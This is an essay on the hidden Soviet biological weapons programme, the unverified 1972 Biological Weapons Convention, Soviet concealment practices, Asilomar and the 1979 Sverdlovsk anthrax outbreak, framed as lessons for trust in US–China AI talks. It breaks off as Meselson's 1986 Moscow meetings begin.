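# The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme and its lessons for trust and verification in AI talks

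## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and its missing inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling weapons that spread disease. States signed it in 1972 and it came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union helped to write it, signed it on the first day, and violated it until the Soviet state ended. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the secret programme, spread over three ministries and Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. Soviet biologists meanwhile kept up their contacts with Western colleagues, and by October 1986 some of them were meeting American scientists in Moscow to discuss biological weapons specifically. The Americans did not learn of the programme from those meetings. The case is relevant to any agreement the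 United States and China might reach on artificial intelligence (AI), because each side would again have to decide how far to trust the other.

Before 1972 the main legal limit was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not forbid owning them, and some states had joined with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union had run an offensive programme since 1928, and the United States since the Second World War. Offensive programmes aim to produce usable weapons, not only vaccines, detectors and other defences.

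### Scientists and the case for a ban

Scientists were discussing how to inspect for biological weapons well before the 1972 treaty. The Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, addressed the subject at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in September 1964. The working group there wanted to slow or stop research before biological weapons came to rival nuclear ones, because small states might then adopt them as a cheap substitute. It proposed a study group on how to bring such research into the open and what an international team would need to investigate an alleged attack. The list of possible members included scientists from Harvard and Moscow, and the Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov was among those who discussed the plans.

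By 1965 the group had a more ambitious idea, a pilot inspection scheme in two Western and two Eastern countries. Its members chose biology because they thought it was important but not yet very sensitive, and they hoped the lessons would carry over to harder areas. John Humphrey, a British member, told the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser that even a successful scheme would matter more as a political gesture than as an obstacle to germ warfare. In hindsight, the group underestimated how sensitive the subject was in Moscow, which already had a programme to protect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) later ran two experimental verification projects, described in the series that includes its *The Prevention of CBW*.

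Diplomats call meetings like these Track II dialogue. The participants, often scientists or former officials, discuss security without officially representing their governments, though they may report back to them. Humphrey's letter to the ministry is a fair example of how this reporting worked.

In the United States, two biologists did much of the lobbying against biological weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, wrote newspaper columns on the danger and built relationships with politicians. In a letter to Matthew Meselson of Harvard, Lederberg (1968) recommended Senator Walter Mondale as a champion for their concerns and urged Meselson to send him material. Meselson testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 April 1969, in a hearing published as *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). That July, he and his Harvard colleague Paul Doty chaired a day-long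 meeting of 29 people, including Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff, at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Joseph Slater, president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the meeting, wrote up the results for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Slater (1969) reported that the group thought biological weapons were too uncertain in their effects to be much needed and added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. He also passed on a proposal from a former ambassador to the United Nations that the United States, on its own, give up using, making, stockpiling and even researching such weapons, while keeping the option of answering a biological attack by other means.

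Nixon announced something close to this on 25 November 1969. Meselson telephoned Kissinger that evening and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to a White House note of the call, Kissinger said that it had, that it showed people inside and outside government working together, and that doing it quietly had made it hard to mobilise objections. It is hard to tell from this how much the scientists influenced the decision, because Kissinger had reason to be gracious and the policy review had begun with a request from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, as the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show. But by the end of 1969 Meselson and Lederberg were well regarded in Washington and publicly tied to the ban. Both later had to judge evidence on whether the Soviet Union was breaking it.

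### What the United States gave up

The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, acknowledged that the United States had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons when the review began. Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all methods of biological warfare, both lethal and incapacitating, and required the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The Army began destroying them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas in July 1971.

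The order confined American biological work to defence, but still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where planners needed it to decide what defences to build. Such research is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or sites can serve both peaceful and military ends. Researchers who test a vaccine against a weapon have to know something about the weapon, and an outside inspector who finds a culture in their freezer cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. Officials knew this, and the minutes of an October 1969 meeting, released by the Nixon Library (2019), include an instruction to clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive research. The order, issued four weeks later, distinguished the two by purpose.

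Nobody outside the United States checked the American renunciation either. Leitenberg describes a disinformation operation in which the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, after November 1969, that a covert American weapons programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and programme scientists and concluded that the messages did not affect Moscow's decision to cheat. The Central Committee papers he cites never mention the messages, but the papers date only from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision taken around 1971.

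### From the British draft to the final text

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and tabled a full draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The Soviet Union objected to separating biological from chemical weapons. *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of talking points for a scientist defending the Western position, lists the Soviet arguments: scientists and diplomats had always treated the two together, both act on living tissue, and splitting them would weaken the Geneva Protocol. Western delegates defended the separation on practical grounds, telling the conference that chemical weapons posed far greater verification problems, according to a July 1970 press report, *GERM WARFARE Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*.

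On 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation changed course and submitted its own draft treaty banning biological weapons. In a memorandum to Kissinger the same day, Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff wrote that Moscow was apparently counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The United States and the Soviet Union then worked from the Soviet text and submitted identical drafts on 5 August.

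Leitenberg holds that in doing so they deleted two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. The negotiating record supports him on the research ban. The British text, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) print in full, forbade "research aimed at production" of biological weapons, and the joint draft has no such clause. This was a real loss, but perhaps a smaller one than it sounds. The British wording covered only research with a forbidden aim, so it too depended on purpose, and the Soviet programme went on to break the surviving clauses on development and production.

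On inspection the record is against him. The British draft contained no routine visits to anyone's laboratories. It offered two complaint procedures:

- A state that believed itself the victim of a biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without waiting for anyone's vote.
- A state that suspected any other breach, such as secret production, had to go to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked.

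The joint draft dropped the first route and kept a version of the second. When a member of Parliament asked in November 1971 what had changed, the minister Joseph Godber named the express ban on use and the Secretary-General's role as the main differences, according to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record. He did not mention inspections. Leitenberg may have the Secretary-General's investigations in mind, since these could have involved visits and would have required the parties' full co-operation. But only a complaint of use would have started them automatically. For any other breach, the Security Council had to request them first, so a state that secretly made weapons but never used them could have hoped for the Council's protection under the British text as much as under the one that replaced it.

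British diplomats fought hardest over whether the treaty should expressly ban the use of biological weapons. Their ambassador, Henry Hainworth, argued on 10 August that without such a ban the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol would remain in force, and that states might grow suspicious of innocent work in each other's laboratories. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* records that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted that the ban was left out. Britain nonetheless joined eleven other states in sponsoring the final text on 28 September 1971.

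Four of its articles matter for what followed.

Article I bans parties from developing, making, holding or obtaining disease agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It also bans weapons and means of delivery. It doesn't list agents or set threshold amounts, so a party that holds a dangerous culture can always offer a justification. Lederberg wrote in a 1977 memorandum that synthetic DNA might also fall outside the ban, because it might count as neither a biological agent nor a toxin. He wanted Washington to declare that it regarded hostile uses as forbidden anyway.

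Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and co-operate in solving problems, but it does not require them to report their facilities. They did not agree to exchange data about permitted biological work until 1986. This exchange is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary or political step that may reduce suspicion but does not prove compliance. Later attempts to add checks on compliance, beginning with an expert group in 1991, have not produced inspections.

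Article VI lets a party that finds a breach complain to the Security Council. The *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), in the Office of the Historian's edition, calls for the complaint to include all possible evidence and obliges every party to co-operate with any investigation the Council undertakes. But the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto an investigation of itself. The call for evidence was a second obstacle, because a government with no right to inspect laboratories would seldom have much to submit.

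**Article X**, which was Article IX in the August draft, commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to carry out the treaty without hampering such work. The treaty thus encouraged contact between Soviet and Western biologists, even though much of what they might exchange was dual use.

### Why Washington signed a treaty it could not check

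Verification means procedures that give one party evidence, beyond the other's word, about whether an agreement is being kept. For example, nuclear inspectors count the fuel at a civilian reactor and compare the total with the operator's books. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger explained to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* why the biological weapons treaty would have no such procedures. He wrote that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, which would have to be extraordinarily intrusive to be effective, for the United States as much as for the Soviet Union. He added that biological weapons were of doubtful military use, and that all the agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate".

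The lack of a better system does not make the available one adequate, so the "hence" in that sentence depends on two other premises: that these weapons had little value, and that the United States had already given up its own. On this view, the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating, and if it complied, the United States would benefit without giving up anything more. The argument was reasonable given what the agencies believed in 1971, but it wrongly assumed that Soviet planners rated the weapons as low as American planners did.

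Mutual suspicion was another reason the treaty lacked inspections. Soviet officials feared that inspections would be a cover for American spying, and the Americans worried that a hidden programme would escape detection, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025).

Without inspections, each state had to rely on its own intelligence, including national technical means, which are methods of watching other states from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. The American–Soviet missile agreements of 1972 relied on satellite images to count missile silos, but such images cannot show what is growing in a vessel inside a factory. France, which refused to sign the treaty and joined only in 1984, raised a different objection. Its representative told the General Assembly in November 1971 that relying on national means was discriminatory, because not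 every state had adequate means of its own, and that the treaty set an extremely dangerous precedent of "disarmament without control".

The US Senate held up the treaty for more than two years because of a dispute over tear gas and herbicides under the Geneva Protocol. In December 1974, *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* addressed the French worry about precedent. Iklé conceded that verifiability was limited and asked senators not to treat the treaty as a model for agreements where the same special conditions did not hold. He argued that refusing to ratify would only throw away the benefit of legally binding other countries not to make weapons that the United States had already given up. The Senate consented within a week. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty together on 26 March 1975, and it came into force that day,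 about three years after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme.

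## How the Soviet programme was hidden inside civilian science, 1971–1989

Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that by the late 1960s the Soviet offensive programme had achieved so little that the military command considered closing it (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept genetics out of Soviet teaching and research until 1964. The Soviet leadership could plausibly have ended its offensive programme, as Nixon ended the American one. Instead it expanded the programme, and biologists had a lot to do with that decision.

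### Who pressed for the expansion

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his thirties. He had risen quickly in the Communist Party, and by the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He had many contacts in the West and probably learned from them how fast molecular biology was advancing, especially recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. He wanted the Soviet Union to catch up and concluded that the army was most likely to fund the work. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

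Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed for their history of the programme named Ovchinnikov as its most influential advocate. Several added that he had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain political power and to fund the scientists he favoured.

Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, modelling his letter on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov argued that national defence required the new biology and that only long-term state funding would deliver it. Pasechnik had not read the letter and relied on what friends in the Academy told him. He was certain that senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav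 Keldysh, had supported Ovchinnikov, but he inferred this from how the Academy worked.

The main advocate in the military was Yefim Smirnov, a physician and former health minister who had run the General Staff's biological directorate since 1954. He needed an answer to colleagues who considered the weapons useless, and Ovchinnikov gave him the argument that the Americans would surely apply genetic engineering to weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The General Staff replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new one, the 15th, which he led until 1985.

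Leitenberg names three groups that kept the programme going afterwards: a few senior academicians, the 15th Directorate, and officials of the Military Industrial Commission, which co-ordinated arms production across Soviet industry. The commission's part in the original decision is less clear. Zilinskas thinks the planners largely bypassed it because few of its staff had clearance or understood the new biology, though he agrees it later became crucial. The Politburo usually left such matters to the generals. Once Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, had made his approval known, lower officials would carry out the plan without asking questions.

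The dates of the programme's expansion are uncertain. Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the end of 1971, and Zilinskas cites a top secret edict of that year ordering the creation of Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief and left for the United States in 1992, gives later dates in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He writes that Ovchinnikov approached the Ministry of Defence in 1972 and that Brezhnev signed the decree in 1973. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute also dated the first decree to 1973. Perhaps the leadership agreed to the expansion in 1971 and issued detailed orders two years later, but the archives that could settle this remain closed.

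### What the weapons were for

Historians know more about who wanted the programme than about how the generals meant to use it. Zilinskas gives several reasons for the decision. The armed forces habitually copied new American technology. They had generous budgets and an existing biological directorate whose leaders wanted it to grow. The General Staff judged that the balance of power favoured the United States and worried about China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969. Brezhnev may also have wanted to reassure critics of his warmer relations with Washington, since he reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that "massive military programs" would continue.

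Another reason was that the planners expected not to be caught. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry in which to hide the work. But secret weapons could not deter an enemy who did not know about them, so they could be useful only in an actual war.

The sources disagree about which war the weapons were for. Zilinskas suggests that they might have been meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear exchange, including those in North America. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could have delivered them to the continental United States outside Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the possible targets. Many of the scientists they interviewed named China, but those scientists were not cleared to see war plans and were repeating what military colleagues had told them. The historian Wellerstein (2012), who heard Leitenberg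 speak that year, wrote in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that even Leitenberg was not sure what the programme was for. Wellerstein considered whether it was the product of an out-of-control bureaucracy, with scientists and generals keen to keep their funding, but he was not fully convinced.

The evidence for the scientists' ambitions is stronger, because it comes from people who knew Ovchinnikov and his institutes. It suggests that some of the pressure for the programme came from scientists whom Western biologists regarded as natural partners.

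### The belief in a secret American programme

Soviet officials also thought that the Americans were cheating. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree that reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The American programme was real at the time, but after Nixon ended it, many in Moscow did not believe that he had. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while the United States was converting them to cancer research, and complained that the tour was superficial. He had a point, because touring a half-empty building could not disprove the theory, then popular in Moscow, that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies.

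Open publications added to Soviet suspicion. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college ran a lead article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet military journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers assumed the same of the American one. Soviet military intelligence also tended to exaggerate American capabilities, which helped generals win money for new weapons.

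The FBI and the US Army made matters worse by planting false reports of a continuing American programme. Their operation had begun in 1965 with a narrower aim, to mislead Soviet scientists about the details of American research. According to Wellerstein, after the Soviets observed an American biological test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, a double agent told them that it had involved a different pathogen from the real one. When officials in Washington stopped the operation in 1971, they had no good way to retract the messages, because a retraction would have sounded like another lie.

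The operation may have encouraged the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders intensified their biological work in January 1973, after receiving the false reports. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". One of the channels he described was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Moscow already believed, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts. They also wrote that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

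Leitenberg found in 2014 that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. That does not contradict the earlier claim, since a government can decide to cheat for its own reasons and then build more of one weapon because it thinks it is in a race.

The false messages could have influenced the decision itself, since they arrived between 1969 and 1971, while Soviet leaders were making it. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had motives unrelated to the double agent, and many officers already assumed the worst about the United States. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never located a site for the supposed American programme. The operation probably gave supporters of expansion a better argument, but the surviving evidence does not show that the decision depended on it.

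### The parts of the programme and its size

The 15th Directorate was the central body and set tasks for the other organisations. Its two main programmes were Ferment, for weapons against people, and Ekology, for weapons against livestock and crops. (*Biohazard* translates the Russian name *Ferment* as Enzyme.) Besides the army's own institutes, four sets of civilian organisations took part.

| Organisation | Its open work | Its part in the offensive programme |
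|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Military medicine and defence against disease | Directed the whole programme; ran closed institutes and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Pharmaceuticals and industrial biology | Research, development and reserve production |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Farming and animal health | Ekology |
| Ministry of Health | Control of epidemics | A small supporting role for its anti-plague institutes |
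| Academy of Sciences | Basic research | Molecular biology and genetics |

Alibek lists four Academy institutes in the Moscow region that worked for the programme, while a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute counted five. Although few of its institutes took part, the Academy was important because it employed many of the scientists who met foreigners.

The counts of sites roughly agree. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, excluding the island test site. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives 47 non-military facilities and five military ones, a total that includes standby factories that would have made weapons only in wartime. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, lists only nine major facilities for the 1980s, five of them belonging to Biopreparat. These counts cover much the same network but use different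 thresholds for inclusion. For example, an Academy institute with one secret laboratory could count as a weapons facility or as a university-style institute with a military contract.

The staff figures are less reliable, because they come mostly from Alibek. *Biohazard* gives more than 60,000 people at the programme's peak in the late 1980s, including about 30,000 at Biopreparat. In the same year, *Issues in Science and Technology* cited him for a total of about 70,000, with some 40,000 at Biopreparat, 15,000 at the military institutes and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. Biopreparat accounts for the whole difference between the two totals, and its staff are the hardest to classify. Only about 9,000 of the 40,000 were scientists and engineers. Many of the others worked in plants that made ordinary products, and whether someone running a pesticide line in a reserve weapons factory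 counts as a biological weapons worker depends on the definition used.

Alibek's figures need some caution for another reason. At the 2012 talk, Leitenberg said that "some of Alibek is right, some is not", and rejected Alibek's account of long-range missiles carrying biological weapons. As second in command of Biopreparat, Alibek was well placed to know its size, but he was less well placed to know about the army's institutes. No officer from the military side has given an honest account of them. Alibek's numbers are best taken to mean that tens of thousands of people were involved.

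### How the concealment worked

Much of the cover was true, since the Soviet Union had a real industry that used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein, and Biopreparat could pass as part of it. At Omutninsk, a town in western Russia, a plant had made pesticides since the 1960s, and the 15th Directorate later added a reserve weapons factory. Alibek and Handelman describe a compound that looked like any other provincial enterprise, where trucks came and went, children played, and the gate guards wore no uniforms. When Alibek, a newly commissioned officer, reported for duty there in uniform in 1975, his commander reprimanded him.

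In 1974 the leadership issued another edict, on developing biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. It had a genuine civilian purpose, but it also gave an innocent explanation for new institutes, larger budgets and foreign purchases. Alibek helped to equip a laboratory at Berdsk, in Siberia, largely with standard machines from the United States and Britain, and an exporter could not have told from the order how the machines would be used.

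Officials prepared a cover story, which they called a legend, for each secret activity. If an outsider learned that an institute was working on a dangerous virus, officials would say its scientists were developing a vaccine. Zilinskas writes that legends were used inside the country as well. Biopreparat's legend for Ferment was Problem 5, a real defensive programme at the anti-plague institutes. A provincial official who asked about the local institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret.

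Defensive research was a clever cover story. The BWC permits it, so the institute did not have to deny that it handled dangerous diseases. The story also explained the fences and guards. With an ordinary commercial cover, the secrecy would have looked suspicious.

The programme also concealed names and identities. The 15th Directorate used the name Post Office Box A-1968, and cables to Omutninsk used another box number. Biopreparat's military staff posed as civilian scientists. Alibek, a colonel who never wore his uniform, had two internal passports, only one of which showed his rank. A general in a special department of the state planning committee managed the programme's budget, because the programme's sponsors did not trust the ordinary civilian planners with it.

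Compartmentation kept most of the programme secret from its own staff by limiting each person's knowledge to what their task required. Anyone who needed to know about the whole programme had to hold a special "F" clearance. The rules were stricter than those for nuclear weapons, because the nuclear programme, unlike this one, was legal. Staff in one ministry rarely knew what another was doing, and even Biopreparat's managers had no access to the high-level decisions behind their orders. According to Wellerstein, Leitenberg said in his 2012 talk that only about four people at the top of the government knew the full story under Gorbachev.

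The state also controlled what scientists published and whom they met. Party committees had to approve institute directors, laboratory heads and journal editors. Anti-plague scientists could publish some of their research, but never with any sign that it served biological defence. A Western reader of Soviet journals would therefore have found scattered papers on dangerous diseases but no hint of any military programme, even the defensive one. That omission was odd, since defensive work was legal and other governments described some of theirs.

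Analysts at the Ministry of Defence followed every project at the anti-plague institutes and asked for whatever interested them. At the Rostov institute, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, broke into a geneticist's office safe and took his handwritten notes, according to two former anti-plague scientists whom Zilinskas cites. Soviet citizens needed official permission to go abroad, so the authorities also decided which biologists would represent the country at foreign conferences.

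### What a scientist at an institute could know

Zilinskas judged that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians who worked on Ferment and Ekology did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. He and Leitenberg interviewed about a dozen former staff of secret weapons laboratories, many of them senior. All had attended KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was conducting offensive research and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. But a technician at an outlying institute, or a chemist with one narrow task, might never have attended such a briefing.

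Alibek was recruited in 1975, when a visitor from Moscow interviewed him at his medical institute in Tomsk and said only that the job had something to do with biological defence. Alibek assumed that this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care. At Omutninsk he signed a pledge of secrecy and filled in forms that described the research as defensive. In a five-minute conversation, a KGB officer then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons, that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed it, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek writes that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

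The young officers soon understood what they were training for, and argued about it over drinks in the town's only restaurant. One of them, also a doctor, asked Alibek how they could do such work. Alibek tried to get a transfer and travelled five hours by train to post a letter to his father, hoping the KGB would not open it. The workers who ran the machines at the factory in the same compound did not know the training's real purpose and thought the officers were pampered graduates.

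Scientists at the anti-plague institutes knew they were working on defence, but apart from perhaps a few directors, they had not heard of Ferment, even when their findings went to it. A biologist from one of these institutes could have sincerely told a foreign colleague that all Soviet work on dangerous diseases was defensive. A scientist's sincerity was therefore poor evidence about the programme, and a visitor would have needed to know the scientist's clearance before deciding how much weight to give an answer.

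Secrecy this tight caused trouble for the people who imposed it, most visibly after the 1979 accident at the army's Sverdlovsk institute. But it worked well at scientific meetings, and the programme's institutes first had a chance to use it at a famous one when the programme was only a few years old.

### The Soviet delegation at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They had voluntarily stopped some of their experiments several months earlier for fear of accidentally creating new diseases. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how they agreed on the terms for starting again. The safety rules that came out of the meeting still apply in the United States, according to the historian of science Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. Scientists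 still cite Asilomar as a model of how a profession can regulate itself.

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. They knew many participants were worried about the weapons, but they feared alarming the public and said the BWC had already dealt with the matter, as South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts. The BWC did not enter into force until a month after the conference. By then, the Soviet government had been using the same new science to justify a larger weapons programme for at least two years.

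A Soviet delegation attended the meeting, and Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that its "affable" members were involved in the secret programme. According to the *South Seattle Emerald*'s summary of his article in *Nature*, three well-respected scientists concealed their links to the weapons work and "played dumb", which fitted the common belief that Soviet biology was far behind. Nobody at the meeting seems to have suspected them.

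The newspaper's version is second-hand, and it is difficult to test whether a delegate who seemed to know little about recombinant DNA was pretending. Soviet genetics was far behind in 1975, which was Ovchinnikov's whole argument for the programme, so the delegate's ignorance may have been real.

A National Library of Medicine caption to a photograph from the conference identifies the head of the delegation, Aleksandr Baev, as director of the Academy's Institute of Molecular Biology. Alibek names that institute among the four that the programme drew in, along with the Institute of Biochemistry and Physiology of Microorganisms at Pushchino, south of Moscow. Baev had helped to set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms there in 1972. He later wrote that he had turned to the field because of American research and news that Congress had voted ten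 million dollars for geneticists. He associated those geneticists with Joshua Lederberg, one of the American campaigners against biological weapons.

These links between institutions make it likely that Baev worked close to the programme, but Alibek does not say when the institutes joined it, and neither he nor Zilinskas documents what Baev had been told by February 1975. Cobb speaks of the delegation as a group and does not say what each member did. Baev may have known a great deal, but it is equally possible that he knew only that the army was paying for some of the work. Weapons were not on the agenda, so his American hosts had little occasion to ask about them.

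## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak: a false account accepted and then disproved, 1979–1994

Four years after Asilomar, an accident gave American scientists a reason to suspect their Soviet colleagues. Anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people, 1,400 km east of Moscow. The bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, the army's closed microbiology institute in the south of the city. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and by the late 1980s several eminent American scientists thought this explanation was probably true.

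### The outbreak and the American charge

The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Nobody seems to have warned the city's doctors, who took a week to confirm what the disease was. According to an extract from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* reproduced by AbeBooks, the pathologist Faina Abramova told her younger colleague Lev Grinberg at a party that she had just autopsied a man who had died of anthrax. Grinberg could not imagine where in Sverdlovsk anyone would catch it. The next day he saw the bodies of three women, all with the same bleeding in the lungs and lymph nodes. Abramova took tissue samples.

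Posters and newspapers warned people against uninspected meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that police shot stray dogs, fire brigades washed down buildings and trees, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

News of the outbreak reached the West through émigrés. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report in October 1979 and a fuller one in early 1980 that described an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. At first the CIA treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), they found roadblocks and decontamination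 trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the defence minister.

By March 1980, American agencies had concluded that an accident at the military site caused the outbreak, which was probably pulmonary anthrax, contracted by inhaling spores (Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, 1980). They also judged that the site had held more of the agent than peaceful work could require, which would violate Article I of the BWC. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but did not think the evidence showed that the site was still producing them.

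That month a State Department spokesman spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" that Moscow had broken the treaty, as quoted in Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied on 20 March that there had been an anthrax outbreak, but that its causes were natural and had nothing to do with the BWC, according to the State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident*. Beecher's *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (1980) reported that the Carter administration rejected the meat explanation and wanted to put its evidence to senior Soviet biologists. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals ran articles that year about infected livestock and meat. Despite their duty to consult under Article V, Soviet officials called the outbreak a domestic health matter and refused for six years to discuss it in detail.

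### Why Meselson doubted the charge

In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He thought the meat explanation was plausible, mainly because of the timing. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that textbooks gave five to seven days between infection and illness, yet new cases had appeared for about six weeks. Contaminated meat could explain the later cases because people could have kept it in refrigerators, while a cloud of spores would have passed quickly. To account for the same delay, American officials supposed that people had first inhaled spores and later eaten meat from cattle that the spores had contaminated.

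So both sides assumed that the incubation period was short. Experiments on monkeys, some published as early as 1956, had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, but nobody seems to have raised these experiments in the debate until much later.

The other evidence was also thin. One CIA source, a doctor who had emigrated from Sverdlovsk to Israel, believed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, but he had not treated any of them. A report from Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had lived in Sverdlovsk on an academy exchange and noticed nothing unusual, also impressed Meselson. However, Ellis had arrived only in mid-April, and a few dozen deaths are easy to miss in a city of that size. Wampler and Blanton suggest that a second American accusation increased Meselson's doubts. The Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known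 as yellow rain in Southeast Asia, and investigations that Meselson took part in eventually found the charge unsubstantiated.

One clue pointed the other way. A Soviet veterinary journal had named some villages with sick livestock, and Meselson found on a map that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought a highway might explain the alignment.

Meselson concluded that somebody had to go to Sverdlovsk. The CIA liked the idea and gave him the institute's coordinates so he could check that his hosts had taken him to the right place. By his account, an official of the Military Industrial Commission agreed to a visit, then withdrew the offer after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Later a health ministry official sent word that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself, to save Meselson the trouble, and that there was nothing there. Meselson was 94 when he told these stories and misdated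 some of his own trips, so the details may be wrong.

### The doctors' account

In August 1986 the Soviet embassy suddenly invited Meselson to Moscow. He spent three days there with four physicians who had worked in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak: Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister; Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, an epidemiologist; Vladimir Nikiforov, who headed a department of infectious diseases in Moscow; and Nikiforov's assistant, Olga Yampolskaya. Meselson's memorandum *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986) records their account.

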